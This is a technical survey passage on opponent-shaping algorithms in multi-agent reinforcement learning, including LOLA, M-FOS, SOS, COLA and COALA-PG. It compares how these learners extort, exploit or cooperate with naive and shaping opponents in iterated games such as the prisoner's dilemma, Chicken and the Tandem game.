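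In the meta-episode that Lu and colleagues plotted, M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating. Tit-for-tat is a good start because it rewards cooperation more strongly than extortion does. Without discounting, a player who raises its rate of cooperation from 0 to 1 gains 1 per round against tit-for-tat, but only 3/7 against an extorter with a factor of 3. M-FOS then alternated between an extortion-like policy and a defecting one, and the naive learner's policy swung back and forth in response.

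The switching explains how the naive learner could fall below −2. While M-FOS defects, a full cooperator gets only −3 per round, and the naive learner's gradient points towards defection. But one gradient step moves its policy only part of the way, and the step comes late because the learner computes it against M-FOS's policy from the previous episode. M-FOS returns to the extortion-like policy before the learner has stopped cooperating, and the gradient points towards cooperation again. If the learner always cooperated, and M-FOS spent equal time on always defecting and on extortion with a factor of 3, the learner would average −2.29 per round and M-FOS −0.36.

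Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the delay. They trained M-FOS against an opponent that saw M-FOS's next policy and took a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply. Changing policy quickly no longer gave M-FOS an advantage, so it had to make cooperation worthwhile within each episode. M-FOS scored −0.71, the same score a fixed extorter with a factor of 3 gets from a full cooperator. When Lu and colleagues plotted the two players' payoffs under the policy M-FOS had learned, the points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under zero-determinant extortion.

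*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes M-FOS as having independently discovered extortion, a strategy that human theorists had identified only recently. The test with the best-responding opponent supports this well. M-FOS's score of −0.51 against a naive learner is weaker evidence, because M-FOS achieved it partly by switching to defection.

Later results support the size of the shaper's advantage better than they support the claim that the naive learner falls below −2. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) reports −0.56 for M-FOS and −2.02 for the naive learner in the same game. Its own method, MeVa, predicts the discounted sum of an agent's returns over future updates and follows the gradient of that prediction. MeVa can only change its policy gradually, yet it scored −0.55 while the naive learner scored −2.00. Both scores are close to the limits for a fixed extorter,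 so sudden changes of policy added little to the shaper's score here.

The learning problem in these experiments was also easy for M-FOS, with exact returns and policies of only five numbers. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a recurrent network with the M-FOS update on sampled play, it defected against naive learners from the start and failed to shape them. They attribute this to the M-FOS update giving too much weight to the current episode relative to later ones. With their own update, the same kind of network got naive learners to cooperate early in the meta-episode and exploited them towards the end, when there was little future cooperation left to lose.

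### Exploitation in matching pennies

Matching pennies separates the two ways of exploiting a learner because it makes extortion impossible. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so there is no joint gain for a shaper to share.

In iterated matching pennies, M-FOS averaged 0.20 per round against a naive learner when trained with PPO, and 0.13 when trained with a genetic algorithm. LOLA averaged only 0.02 because it moved towards playing heads and tails with equal probability, which averages 0. M-FOS kept drawing the naive learner towards one side of the coin and then switching to the winning reply, so the learner was always adapting to a policy that M-FOS was about to abandon. Cooijmans and colleagues call this dynamical exploitation, to distinguish it from the threats and rewards in a fixed policy.

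Cooijmans and colleagues also found a mistake in the original comparison. Lu and colleagues had treated a policy trained for one role, matching or mismatching the coins, as if it could play the other. The mistake made one baseline's results meaningless, but Cooijmans and colleagues still report scores against a naive learner of 0.20 for M-FOS and 0.24 for MeVa.

### When does the shaped player gain?

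A shaper with a fixed policy can't switch policies to exploit a learner's delay in adapting. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained such shapers in *The Good Shepherd*. In an inner loop, a naive learner takes 50 gradient steps against the shaper's fixed policy. In an outer loop, the shaper changes that policy to raise its total return over the learner's whole training, and then meets a new learner. One version differentiates through all 50 steps. Another tries slightly altered policies and moves towards those that earned more, so it doesn't need access to the learner's internals.

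Balaguer and colleagues tested how far a trained, fixed policy could exploit a naive learner in 12 symmetric games with two players and two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. They compared the policy with standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, always defecting and always cooperating, and with the version of LOLA that used derivatives. The trained policy beat the best alternative only in the prisoner's dilemma. It matched the best alternative in the other 11 games, so a fixed policy had little room to improve on standard strategies.

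Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, compared fixed and changing policies directly. Their own method, named Shaper, uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from one inner episode to the next. The naive learners used PPO on sampled play in games of finite length. In the IPD, mutual cooperation paid −1 and mutual defection −2. Each cell gives the average reward per round of the agent in that row, then of the naive learner it played:

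| Agent | IPD | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |

Good Shepherd used a fixed policy and gained only slightly more than the naive learner. M-FOS and Shaper could change their policies while the learner trained, and the learner did worse than both. Good Shepherd's split may have been relatively generous because the learner had to start cooperating quickly. A harsher policy takes a larger share of the gains, but the learner takes longer to start cooperating.

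Shaper's result is the most extreme. A score of −2.8 means that the naive learner cooperated in nearly every round while Shaper defected in about nine out of ten. The learner may not have learned to defect because it rarely tried defecting and so got few samples of the higher reward.

Khan and colleagues tested how much of this exploitation depends on memory between episodes by erasing Shaper's memory after each one. In one test, the naive learner stopped updating after two episodes, so Shaper could no longer shape it and the best course was to defect from then on. Shaper scored −0.8 and the learner −2.0 with the memory intact, compared with −1.25 and −1.75 with it erased. In matching pennies with two-round episodes, erasing the memory reduced Shaper's score from 0.5 to 0. With 100-round episodes, erasing it made no difference, because Shaper could infer the learner's current policy within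 one episode.

A naive learner can also gain from a shaper that exploits it, if shaping makes both players more productive. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in a game where two players harvest apples, clean a river so that more apples grow, and can temporarily freeze each other. The shapers got naive learners to do more of the cleaning than the shapers did. But the naive learners also attacked less, and they earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods.

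Whether a shaper exploits naive learners also depends on its own goal. Balaguer and colleagues used their method to train a shaper whose reward was the average welfare of the players it shaped. Four players each decided how much of an initial sum to put into a common fund, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the shaper divided it among them. If the shaper divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 for each unit it contributes, so naive learners learn to keep their money. The trained shaper's division led to higher welfare than an equal split, a random split or two rules based on players' contributions.

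The advantage remained when people replaced the naive learners. Balaguer and colleagues recruited 236 groups of four for games of ten rounds and paid the players according to their returns. When a player dropped out, the researchers substituted random choices and excluded them from the analysis. These made up 39% of all responses, so the human result is less secure than the simulated one.

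## What happens when one shaper meets another?

A LOLA agent chooses its update by assuming that the other agent will take a naive step. This assumption is correct against a naive learner but wrong when two LOLA agents meet. The harm from this mistake depends on the game. Pairs of LOLA agents still learned to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), but in other games they do worse than two naive learners.

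### The Tandem game

Letcher and colleagues built a small game in which the mistake hurts both agents. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways. One pedals with force x and the other with force y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The tandem moves smoothly only if the two forces roughly cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Each tries to make its own loss as small as possible:

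L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

The total loss depends only on the sum x + y. It is lowest, at −0.5, when the sum is ½.

A naive rider moves down the slope of its own loss, and that slope is 2(x + y) − 2 for both riders. Both push harder while x + y is below 1 and ease off while it is above 1. They settle at x + y = 1, which gives a total loss of 0 and is already more pedalling than is best for the pair.

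Suppose both riders use LOLA in its exact form, without the Taylor expansion, and a look-ahead rate of 0.1. Agent 1 expects y to change by −0.2(x + y − 1), which would make the sum 0.8(x + y) + 0.2. It therefore expects an extra unit of its own force to raise the sum by only 0.8, because agent 2 should respond by reducing its force by 0.2, and so it underestimates the harm of pushing harder. Agent 1 stops increasing its force only when the expected sum reaches 1.25, which happens when the actual sum is 1.3125.

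Agent 2 makes the same calculation. When x + y is 1.3125, each agent expects the other to ease off by 0.0625, but neither does. Their combined loss is about 0.82. Shaping and naive learning both change x and y by equal amounts, so from the same starting point each agent ends up 0.41 worse off with shaping than with naive learning.

The result is slightly worse with the Taylor expansion. The sum settles at (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α), where α is the look-ahead rate. At α = 0.1, the sum is 4/3 and the riders' average loss is 4/9, the same loss Letcher and colleagues measured over 300 runs. A smaller rate reduces the overshoot but never removes it, and it slows learning.

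The same pushing works very well against a naive partner. If both riders take steps of size 0.1, the sum of their forces settles at about 1.12. From then on, the LOLA rider's force rises by about 0.024 per update and the naive rider's falls by the same amount, so the LOLA rider's loss falls without limit while the naive rider's rises without limit. Letcher and colleagues call LOLA's behaviour "arrogant" because each agent pushes forward expecting the other to comply.

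In the IPD, two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate through the same wrong assumption that the other is naive, probably because influence works differently there. In the tandem game, a rider can only influence its partner by pushing harder, which leaves both worse off. In the IPD, LOLA's shaping term makes an agent reciprocate more. The other LOLA agent isn't naive, but its update still contains the naive gradient, so it responds to reciprocity by cooperating more. Once each agent returns enough of the other's cooperation, both naive gradients point towards cooperation as well.

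### Stable Opponent Shaping

A fixed point is a pair of policies at which each agent's own gradient is zero, so naive learners stop there. It is stable, roughly, if small deviations from it don't grow. Every point with x + y = 1 in the Tandem game is a stable fixed point, and LOLA moves away from all of them because its shaping term isn't zero there. LookAhead, which predicts the other agent's step without trying to influence it, stays at them because its prediction term is zero when the other agent isn't moving. But LookAhead mostly defects in the IPD.

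Letcher and colleagues combined the two in Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS. Write u for the LookAhead update of both agents together and w for their shaping terms. SOS moves in the direction

u + p · w,

where p lies between 0 and 1. At p = 0 this is LookAhead and at p = 1 it is LOLA. SOS calculates p afresh at every step, as the smaller of two numbers:

- The first number limits how far shaping can work against LookAhead. If u and w don't oppose each other, it is 1. If they do, it is a|u|²/|u · w|, capped at 1, where a is a constant between 0 and 1. The combined step then always keeps at least a fraction 1 − a of LookAhead's progress in its own direction.
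- The second number switches shaping off near a fixed point. When the length of the agents' naive gradient falls below a threshold b, it is the square of that length. Otherwise it is 1.

In the Tandem game, LOLA stops at a sum of 4/3 because u and w are equal and opposite there. With a = ½, SOS sets p to ½ at that point, so LookAhead outweighs shaping and the sum falls. As the sum approaches 1, p goes to 0. SOS averaged a loss of 0 over 300 runs, and it moved away from LOLA's stopping points even when it started on them. In the IPD, SOS kept LOLA's advantage, and both methods mostly learned tit-for-tat, with almost identical losses.

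Letcher and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one. They also proved that it can converge only to a fixed point, and that from a random start it almost surely avoids nearby strict saddles, which are fixed points that the agents can slide away from in some direction.

These guarantees are local, so SOS can still diverge from a bad starting point, and it will converge to a nearby stable fixed point whether the payoffs there are good or poor. The convergence proof also assumes isolated fixed points, but those of the Tandem game form a line, so the support for SOS in that game comes from experiments.

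SOS does not resolve the inconsistency, because each agent still models the other as naive when far from a fixed point. The two agents also need a common value of p, which depends on both of their gradients, so the guarantees apply to a pair that has adopted SOS together. Willi and colleagues describe the corrections to LOLA as ad hoc. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) repeats the criticism, but the method it proposes still assumes full access to the other agent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

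### Higher-order LOLA

Another fix is to correct the assumption about the other agent. Second-order LOLA assumes that the other agent uses ordinary LOLA. This assumption holds against a LOLA agent but fails when two second-order agents meet, and two third-order agents have the same problem. Each order also needs a higher derivative than the one before, and high derivatives are hard to estimate from sampled play.

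Willi and colleagues studied what happens if this continues forever. Let h₁ⁿ be agent 1's update at order n, where order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. Each order responds to the one below it:

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α ∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)],

with the matching formula for agent 2. The minus sign is there because the agents reduce a loss. If the updates and their derivatives converge as n grows, the limit has no inconsistency left, since each agent then responds to the update that the other really makes.

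In the Tandem game with a rate of 0.1, the sequence converges. The value of x + y at which the learners come to rest is 1.3125 at order 1, about 1.12 at order 2 and about 1.19 at order 3, and it approaches about 1.17 as the order increases. With a rate of 1, the sequence diverges, because the update at order n is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y), and its first term doubles with every extra level of reasoning. The recursion implies that the cut-off between convergence and divergence in this game is a rate of 3/8. The cut-off varies between games, and Willi and colleagues found one between 0.01 and 0.05 in Chicken.

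Willi and colleagues disproved an earlier claim that competitive gradient descent, a method from 2019, gives the infinite-order update in a single formula. The method's series expansion gives higher-order LookAhead, which has no shaping term, and agents trained with it defect in the IPD.

### COLA

Willi and colleagues' own method, Consistent LOLA or COLA, looks for the end of the sequence directly. Two update functions f₁ and f₂ are consistent if, for every pair of policies,

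f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))]

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)].

COLA represents f₁ and f₂ as neural networks. It samples many pairs of policies, measures how much the two sides of each equation differ, and trains the networks to reduce the difference. The trained networks supply the updates when the agents learn the game. This method needs only second derivatives, and it works where the infinite sequence diverges. In the Tandem game with a rate of 1, Willi and colleagues' measure of inconsistency was 128 for LOLA, 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA and practically zero for COLA.

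The next table gives the resting points of the Tandem game at a rate of 0.1, calculated from the update formulas:

| Both agents use | x + y | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, LookAhead or SOS | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA, exact | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| LOLA, with the Taylor expansion | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Second-order LOLA, exact | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| Consistent updates | 1.17 | 0.40 |

Consistency removes only about half of exact LOLA's loss. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can also fail to stay at stable fixed points. For a rate of 1, they found a consistent pair of updates that stays at none of the Tandem game's stable fixed points, and for any positive rate, no pair of linear consistent updates stays at more than one. This was a surprise because earlier work had attributed LOLA's failure to stay at such points to its inconsistency.

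The formulas show where the remaining loss comes from. At a sum of 1.17, each rider correctly predicts that the other will not move. It also calculates that if it pushed one unit harder, the other would ease off by about 0.15, so it counts only about 85% of its own push's effect on the sum. Both riders discount their pushing this way at the same time. Letcher and colleagues had already pointed to a timing error in LOLA, which differentiates as if the other agent could respond to a change within the same step, although that agent can't see the change until the next step. COLA differentiates in the same way.

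Consistent updates also need not be unique. In the Tandem game with a rate of 1, both −2(x + y + 1) and −½(x + y − 2) satisfy the consistency equations when both agents use the same update. The first moves x + y further from its resting point of −1 at each step, while the second brings x + y to 2 in a single step. COLA found similar solutions from run to run, but Willi and colleagues left open whether solutions exist in every game, and they tested only small two-player games.

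COLA helps most clearly at high look-ahead rates. In a game where one agent's loss is xy and the other's is −xy, LOLA and SOS spiral outwards for any rate above 1. Willi and colleagues proved that the linear consistent update converges at every rate, and faster at higher ones.

Another test was a one-round ultimatum game. The first player divides $10 either equally or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and the second can reject the unequal offer, which leaves both with nothing. Only COLA reliably reached the equal split at a high look-ahead rate, while every method reached the unequal split at low rates.

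COLA's results in the IPD are more mixed. With a rate of 0.03, every method defected. With a rate of 1, COLA learned a noisier version of tit-for-tat than plain LOLA did. COLA came close to the best total payoff, but its updates were much less consistent than in most of the other games.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that SOS and COLA still need the other agent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, as LOLA does.

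### Can another learner exploit LOLA?

If second-order LOLA could exploit LOLA, agents would have a reason to move to even higher orders. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the IPD with exact gradients. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round, and mutual defection gives −2. Two LOLA agents scored −1.04 each. When one switched to second-order LOLA, it scored −1.17 and the remaining LOLA agent scored −1.14, so both did worse, and the agent that switched lost more. Second-order LOLA also did worse than LOLA against a naive learner, scoring −1.46 compared with −1.28. In that case, it wrongly assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent.

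Foerster and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that two LOLA agents form a stable pair among gradient methods, though they didn't claim to have proved it.

Lu and colleagues later found that M-FOS can exploit LOLA. They used the same payoffs and trained M-FOS against LOLA with each of its two optimisers. The cooperation rates below are calculated from the scores:

| M-FOS optimiser | M-FOS's score | LOLA's score | M-FOS's cooperation rate | LOLA's cooperation rate |
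|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | −0.73 | −2.09 | 36% | 82% |
| PPO | −1.03 | −1.02 | 98% | 97% |

When trained with the genetic algorithm, M-FOS exploited LOLA so thoroughly that LOLA would have done better by always defecting. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, the two agents cooperated almost all the time and M-FOS gained nothing over its opponent. LOLA has a weakness that PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, didn't find despite plenty of training. PPO did better than the genetic algorithm against naive learners, so the genetic algorithm isn't simply the better optimiser.

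In matching pennies, M-FOS beat LOLA with both optimisers. It won 0.19 per round with PPO and 0.10 with the genetic algorithm.

The match was uneven, however. M-FOS trains over many lifetimes of its opponent and keeps what it has learned each time LOLA restarts with a new random policy. In each generation, the genetic algorithm compared 2,048 versions of the M-FOS network. LOLA had no comparable training against M-FOS and applied a fixed formula that assumes a naive opponent.

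LOLA also had an advantage, because it could differentiate through the other agent's payoffs, which M-FOS never observed. But M-FOS observed both agents' exact policies, which fully determine LOLA's next update. LOLA was therefore predictable to M-FOS, which could train against it for as long as needed. The result shows that an agent with that much practice against LOLA can exploit its update rule. It doesn't show which would win if neither had trained against the other.

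### M-FOS against itself

Two M-FOS agents don't face LOLA's regress, because M-FOS makes no assumption about how its opponent learns. But the original difficulty returns with meta-policies, the rules the agents use to choose policies, because each agent adjusts its own while the other's is also changing. Lu and colleagues point out that this is independent learning in a game with several equilibria, so the result is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point.

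Lu and colleagues dealt with this through a training schedule. At first, M-FOS played only against naive learners. They then slowly lowered the probability of facing one until M-FOS played only against other M-FOS agents. They modelled the schedule on the tracing procedure from game theory, in which players start with a shared expectation of how a rational player would behave and then repeatedly adjust to each other.

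After this schedule, pairs of M-FOS agents scored −1.01 each in the IPD, just short of full cooperation, and most of their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. Pairs of LOLA agents scored −1.09 in the same experiments. The −1.01 score is for M-FOS combined with the schedule, and Lu and colleagues report it only for PPO.

### Chicken

Chicken punishes two aggressive players much more than the IPD does. In Lu and colleagues' version, both players get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, each gets −100. These are the average scores with M-FOS trained by PPO:

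| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS | Naive | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| M-FOS, random start | LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS, chosen start | LOLA | 0.5 | −1.5 |

In the game of chicken, two LOLA agents crashed in about 86% of rounds. This rate can be calculated from their scores because the two agents' payoffs add up to 0 in every outcome except a crash. Lu and colleagues observed that, against most random policies, a LOLA agent goes straight with high probability after a single update. Going straight is very profitable against a naive learner, which gives way, but another LOLA agent also goes straight, and the two crash. The same problem occurs in the Tandem game, where the stakes are much lower.

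LOLA's speed gives it an advantage over M-FOS. M-FOS normally begins with a random policy, and by the time it can choose a new one, LOLA is already going straight. M-FOS then scores −1 if it swerves and −100 if it goes straight, so it swerves. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting policy as well, LOLA was the one that swerved in almost every round. The two still crashed about once in 200 rounds, so M-FOS scored 0.5 instead of nearly 1.

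Results from a simpler method, Multiagent MAML, also suggest that the starting policy matters. Multiagent MAML learns only a good starting policy, then updates it naively. It still lost to LOLA, scoring −0.42 against 0.40, but it did better than M-FOS with a random starting policy.

Willi and colleagues ran Chicken with the same payoffs. At high look-ahead rates, LOLA with the Taylor expansion crashed, and so did SOS, whose guarantees hold only for small enough steps. COLA, higher-order LOLA and exact LOLA all swerved. Chicken was the only game where they found that the Taylor and exact versions of LOLA learned different behaviour. But the Taylor expansion can't fully explain the crashes, because Lu and colleagues write LOLA in its exact form and their agents crashed too.

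## Why do learners that extort naive ones cooperate with each other?

M-FOS agents extorted naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but they cooperated with each other after a training schedule that began with naive learners and ended in self-play. Pairs of LOLA agents also cooperated, although each wrongly assumed that the other was naive. Meulemans and colleagues (ICLR 2025) offer one explanation for both results. A policy that extorts a naive learner makes cooperation the best reply to it, so naive learners and other shapers both learn to cooperate when they train against it.

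The main evidence comes from an iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) with exact gradients. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. All agents use memory-one policies, which consist of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A shaper keeps these probabilities fixed for a whole meta-episode, while a naive learner takes a gradient step after each inner episode. The shaper then differentiates its total return through all of the learner's steps and updates its policy.

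### Two extorters meet

Shapers that trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even when they started from pure defection. Meulemans and colleagues found that the shapers' policies from 64 runs closely fit Press and Dyson's formula for extortion, while random policies did not. They didn't expect an exact match, because the formula leaves out discounting and the time a learner takes to start cooperating.

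They then trained two of these extorters against each other, and both became cooperative. The extorter with a factor of 3 from the earlier example shows why. When two copies of it play each other, they eventually defect in the same round. The policy never cooperates after DD, so both get 0 from then on.

Suppose one of them now cooperates once. It loses 1 in that round, but the other cooperates with probability 0.5 in the next. The first agent gains 2.25 on average from the moves that follow, before both return to defection, so its net gain without discounting is 1.25. The other agent gains three times as much, 3.75, but this doesn't affect the first agent's gradient. Cooperating is also better than defecting by 1.25 in each of the other four situations, so the whole gradient points towards cooperation.

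When two shapers play each other, neither holds out for a larger share, because holding out only works on an agent that learns during the meta-episode. A naive learner cooperates more from one inner episode to the next, and the shaper's gradient includes the later rewards. Another shaper doesn't change its policy until the meta-episode ends, so the gradient doesn't include any concessions it makes afterward. Each shaper therefore uses the plain gradient ∇₁V₁ against the other, as a naive learner would.

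As the two agents cooperate more, fewer rounds follow a defection. The gradient weights each action probability by how often its situation comes up, so the agents' responses to defection change more and more slowly. They therefore stay reciprocal enough to keep cooperating.

The same mechanism explains why M-FOS needed to start with naive learners. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners, where it learned to extort, and then in self-play, which turned extortion into cooperation. Lee and colleagues repeated this schedule in a game where mutual cooperation gives 3 and mutual defection 1, and M-FOS pairs scored 2.99. When they matched different kinds of shapers that had trained only against naive learners, the shapers scored between 1.04 and 1.42.

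### The two gradients in a mixed pool

A mixed pool combines the two kinds of training instead of running one after the other. If a share p of the opponents are naive learners, a shaper follows

p · ∇₁S(θ₁) + (1 − p) · ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Here S is the shaper's total return over a naive learner's training, averaged over learners with random starting policies, and θ₂ is the current policy of another shaper. The two gradients pull in different directions, depending on what the shapers currently do:

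| Shapers' current policy | Gradient from naive learners | Gradient from other shapers |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Towards rewarding cooperation | No incentive to cooperate |
| Extort | Towards keeping the larger share | Towards cooperating more |
| Always cooperate | Towards punishing defection | Towards defecting |

In experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, pools that mixed shapers with naive learners reached cooperation, while pools of only shapers stayed in mutual defection. The researchers ran each experiment with 32 random seeds.

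The shaper-only pools fail because only the second gradient remains at p = 0. That gradient is the naive update, so these shapers are effectively naive learners. The result doesn't show that shapers would defect if they could observe and influence each other's learning. LOLA agents take each other's next update into account, and they cooperate without any real naive learners in the pool.

### Why mutual defection stops being an equilibrium

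Meulemans and colleagues checked numerically whether an agent in the mixed pool could gain from a small change away from mutual defection. They used the five probabilities directly as parameters and ignored gradients that would push a probability below 0. With any share of naive learners above zero, only the probability of cooperating after DC had a nonzero gradient.

After a DC round, in which the shaper defected and the other agent cooperated, the shaper can reward that cooperation by cooperating next. An agent that always defects never reaches CC or CD, so changing its response to those has no effect. Cooperating in the first round or after DD lowers its payoff without rewarding cooperation, so the gradient would reduce the probabilities of cooperating there, but they are already 0.

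Another shaper that always defects never produces a DC round either. The first small move away from defection therefore doesn't lower a shaper's payoff against other shapers, and it raises its payoff against naive learners. Even a small reward for cooperation slows a naive learner's shift toward defection, so the shaper gains before the reward is large enough to reverse that shift.

Meulemans and colleagues also trained agents that started with a cooperation probability of 0.01 in every situation. These agents quickly learned to shape naive learners but took longer to cooperate with each other, because shaping gave them little reason to cooperate in the first round. Once their policies rewarded cooperation, the plain gradient from playing each other began to favour cooperating in the first round too. Their scores against each other then rose abruptly towards the score for full cooperation.

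Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed pool either. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved to a slightly different policy that got naive learners to cooperate sooner, but these agents still cooperated fully with each other. Both tests used eight random seeds.

### Why looking further ahead can hurt LOLA

LOLA contains the same two influences, but its naive learner is imaginary. With M look-ahead steps, agent 1 starts from the other agent's real parameters and simulates M naive updates:

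θ₂⁽⁰⁾ = θ₂ and θ₂⁽ᵠ⁾ = θ₂⁽ᵠ⁻¹⁾ + η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂⁽ᵠ⁻¹⁾), for q = 1, …, M.

It then differentiates V₁(θ₁, θ₂⁽ᴹ⁾) through all M updates. This is the version that Foerster and colleagues introduced with DiCE.

When each agent simulates only one or two of its opponent's learning steps, the simulated opponent stays close to the real one. The agent's gradient then includes both the incentive to shape the opponent and most of the incentive to reply well to the opponent's current policy. If the opponent extorts, the second incentive favours cooperation. With many steps, shaping changes the simulated opponent so much that it no longer resembles the real one, and each agent trains to extort a cooperative learner that doesn't exist.

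Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients, using 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 look-ahead steps and 64 random seeds. The pairs cooperated with few steps and got low rewards with many. To check whether the 20-step agents had simply learned to defect, they froze one agent's final policy and trained a new naive learner against it. The naive learner cooperated and got the smaller share of the reward, so the LOLA agent had learned to extort.

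In the last test, they mixed the plain gradient back into LOLA's update:

w · (LOLA's gradient) + (1 − w) · ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Meulemans and colleagues used w = 1 for one or two steps, 0.75 for three, 0.6 for ten and 0.4 for twenty. The agents with many steps earned higher rewards as a result, which is good evidence that they had been missing the incentive to respond to their real opponent. But the researchers chose w separately for each number of steps, so the test shows only that a suitable mixture works.

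Exact gradients also remove a problem with earlier tests. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the official code for LOLA with DiCE used only one fixed random seed and that its performance varied greatly with the seed.

### COALA-PG

In larger games, a shaper has to estimate its gradient from sampled play. A naive learner usually plays a batch of games at once with the same policy, then makes one update based on all of them. The shaper's move in one game therefore affects its later rewards in every game of the batch.

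COALA-PG, short for co-agent learning-aware policy gradients, gives each move credit for all of these effects. Its gradient is the average, over many meta-episodes, of

Σ_b Σ_l C(b, l) · ∇ log π(a | h).

The sums run over the games b and the moves l. The shaper chose action a in game b after seeing the history h, which covers all earlier episodes of that game. The credit for the move is

C(b, l) = (1/B) · [N(b, l) + Σ_b′ F(b′)].

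N(b, l) is the reward the shaper collects in game b from move l to the end of the current episode. F(b′) is its reward in game b′ over all later episodes, and the sum includes all B games. Current-episode rewards in the other games don't count, because the move can't affect those games until the learner updates.

Suppose, for example, that the shaper plays two games with the learner and cooperates in game 1 to reward it, which lowers the shaper's own reward in the current episode by 1. The learner's update then raises the shaper's later reward by 0.8 in each game. The true change in the shaper's average return per game is (−1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/2 = +0.3, so cooperating was worthwhile.

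Meulemans and colleagues compare COALA-PG with two other rules. One is the M-FOS update, which averages later rewards over the batch but doesn't divide the current reward by B. The other treats each game separately and ignores the effect on other games. If the batch grows to 16 games, a single move has one eighth as much influence on the learner's update, so assume that it raises later reward by 0.1 per game:

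| Rule | Change in credit, 2 games | Change in credit, 16 games |
|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | +0.3 | +0.04 |
| M-FOS | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Each game separately | −0.1 | −0.06 |

Only COALA-PG reinforces the move. Its credit for a single move shrinks as the batch grows, but it adds up the credits from all the games, so if the shaper makes the same kind of move in every game, the total is 0.6 for either batch size. Under the other two rules, the benefit of shaping becomes negligible next to the immediate loss as the batch grows. Meulemans and colleagues measured the two parts of the gradient during training and found this imbalance in both of them but not in COALA-PG.

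COALA-PG requires labels during training that identify which opponents are naive learners, but it doesn't need second derivatives or the other agent's parameters. Another shaper doesn't update between inner episodes, so parallel games against it are independent, and each move gets credit only for rewards in its own game. The policy doesn't receive the labels and has to infer the opponent's type from the history.

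### The IPD with neural networks

Meulemans and colleagues used COALA-PG to train recurrent neural networks in an IPD with the same payoffs as before. Each meta-episode had 20 inner episodes of ten rounds, and each batch had 16 parallel games. The naive learners used the same kind of network but observed only the current inner episode. In the mixed pool, four shapers trained together, and each played against a naive learner three quarters of the time. All results come from five random seeds.

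The COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, as they had with exact gradients. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners from training, the agents no longer cooperated. LOLA with DiCE also behaved as it had with exact gradients.

Agents trained with the M-FOS update ended up defecting, even in the mixed pool. The M-FOS pairs that cooperated in 2022 used exact returns and memory-one policies, so they didn't have to estimate the effect of individual moves from a batch. Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the M-FOS update from its public code and applied it to their own network, so their result is evidence against the update rule, not the whole original system.

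COALA-PG agents also trained with M-FOS agents, again with naive learners in the pool. COALA-PG scored 0.850 and M-FOS 0.853, where mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0. The M-FOS agents had failed to learn shaping, but against other shapers they used the ordinary policy gradient, and they learned to cooperate once they met partners that rewarded it. This fits the proposed mechanism well, which requires only that the second agent learn a good reply.

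Meulemans and colleagues didn't test COALA-PG against LOLA. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA agents, because a LOLA agent's entire training would be a single meta-episode for COALA-PG, which could train against one new LOLA agent after another.

### CleanUp-lite

In CleanUp-lite, two players harvest apples, clean a river and can freeze each other. The grid has five rows and four columns, with the orchard on the left and the river on the right. New dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35 at each step. An apple appears with probability 1 − P/3, where P is the number of dirty cells, and no apples appear once P reaches 3. Each apple is worth 1 point to the player who takes it, and cleaning earns nothing. A successful attack freezes the other player for five steps.

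Meulemans and colleagues trained shapers with three methods, including COALA-PG, in a mixed pool where three quarters of the opponents were naive learners. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they earned more than agents trained with the other methods. They attacked less and divided the cleaning more fairly, which kept the river cleaner and produced more apples. They also attacked each other less than COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners attacked those learners. The results come from five random seeds.

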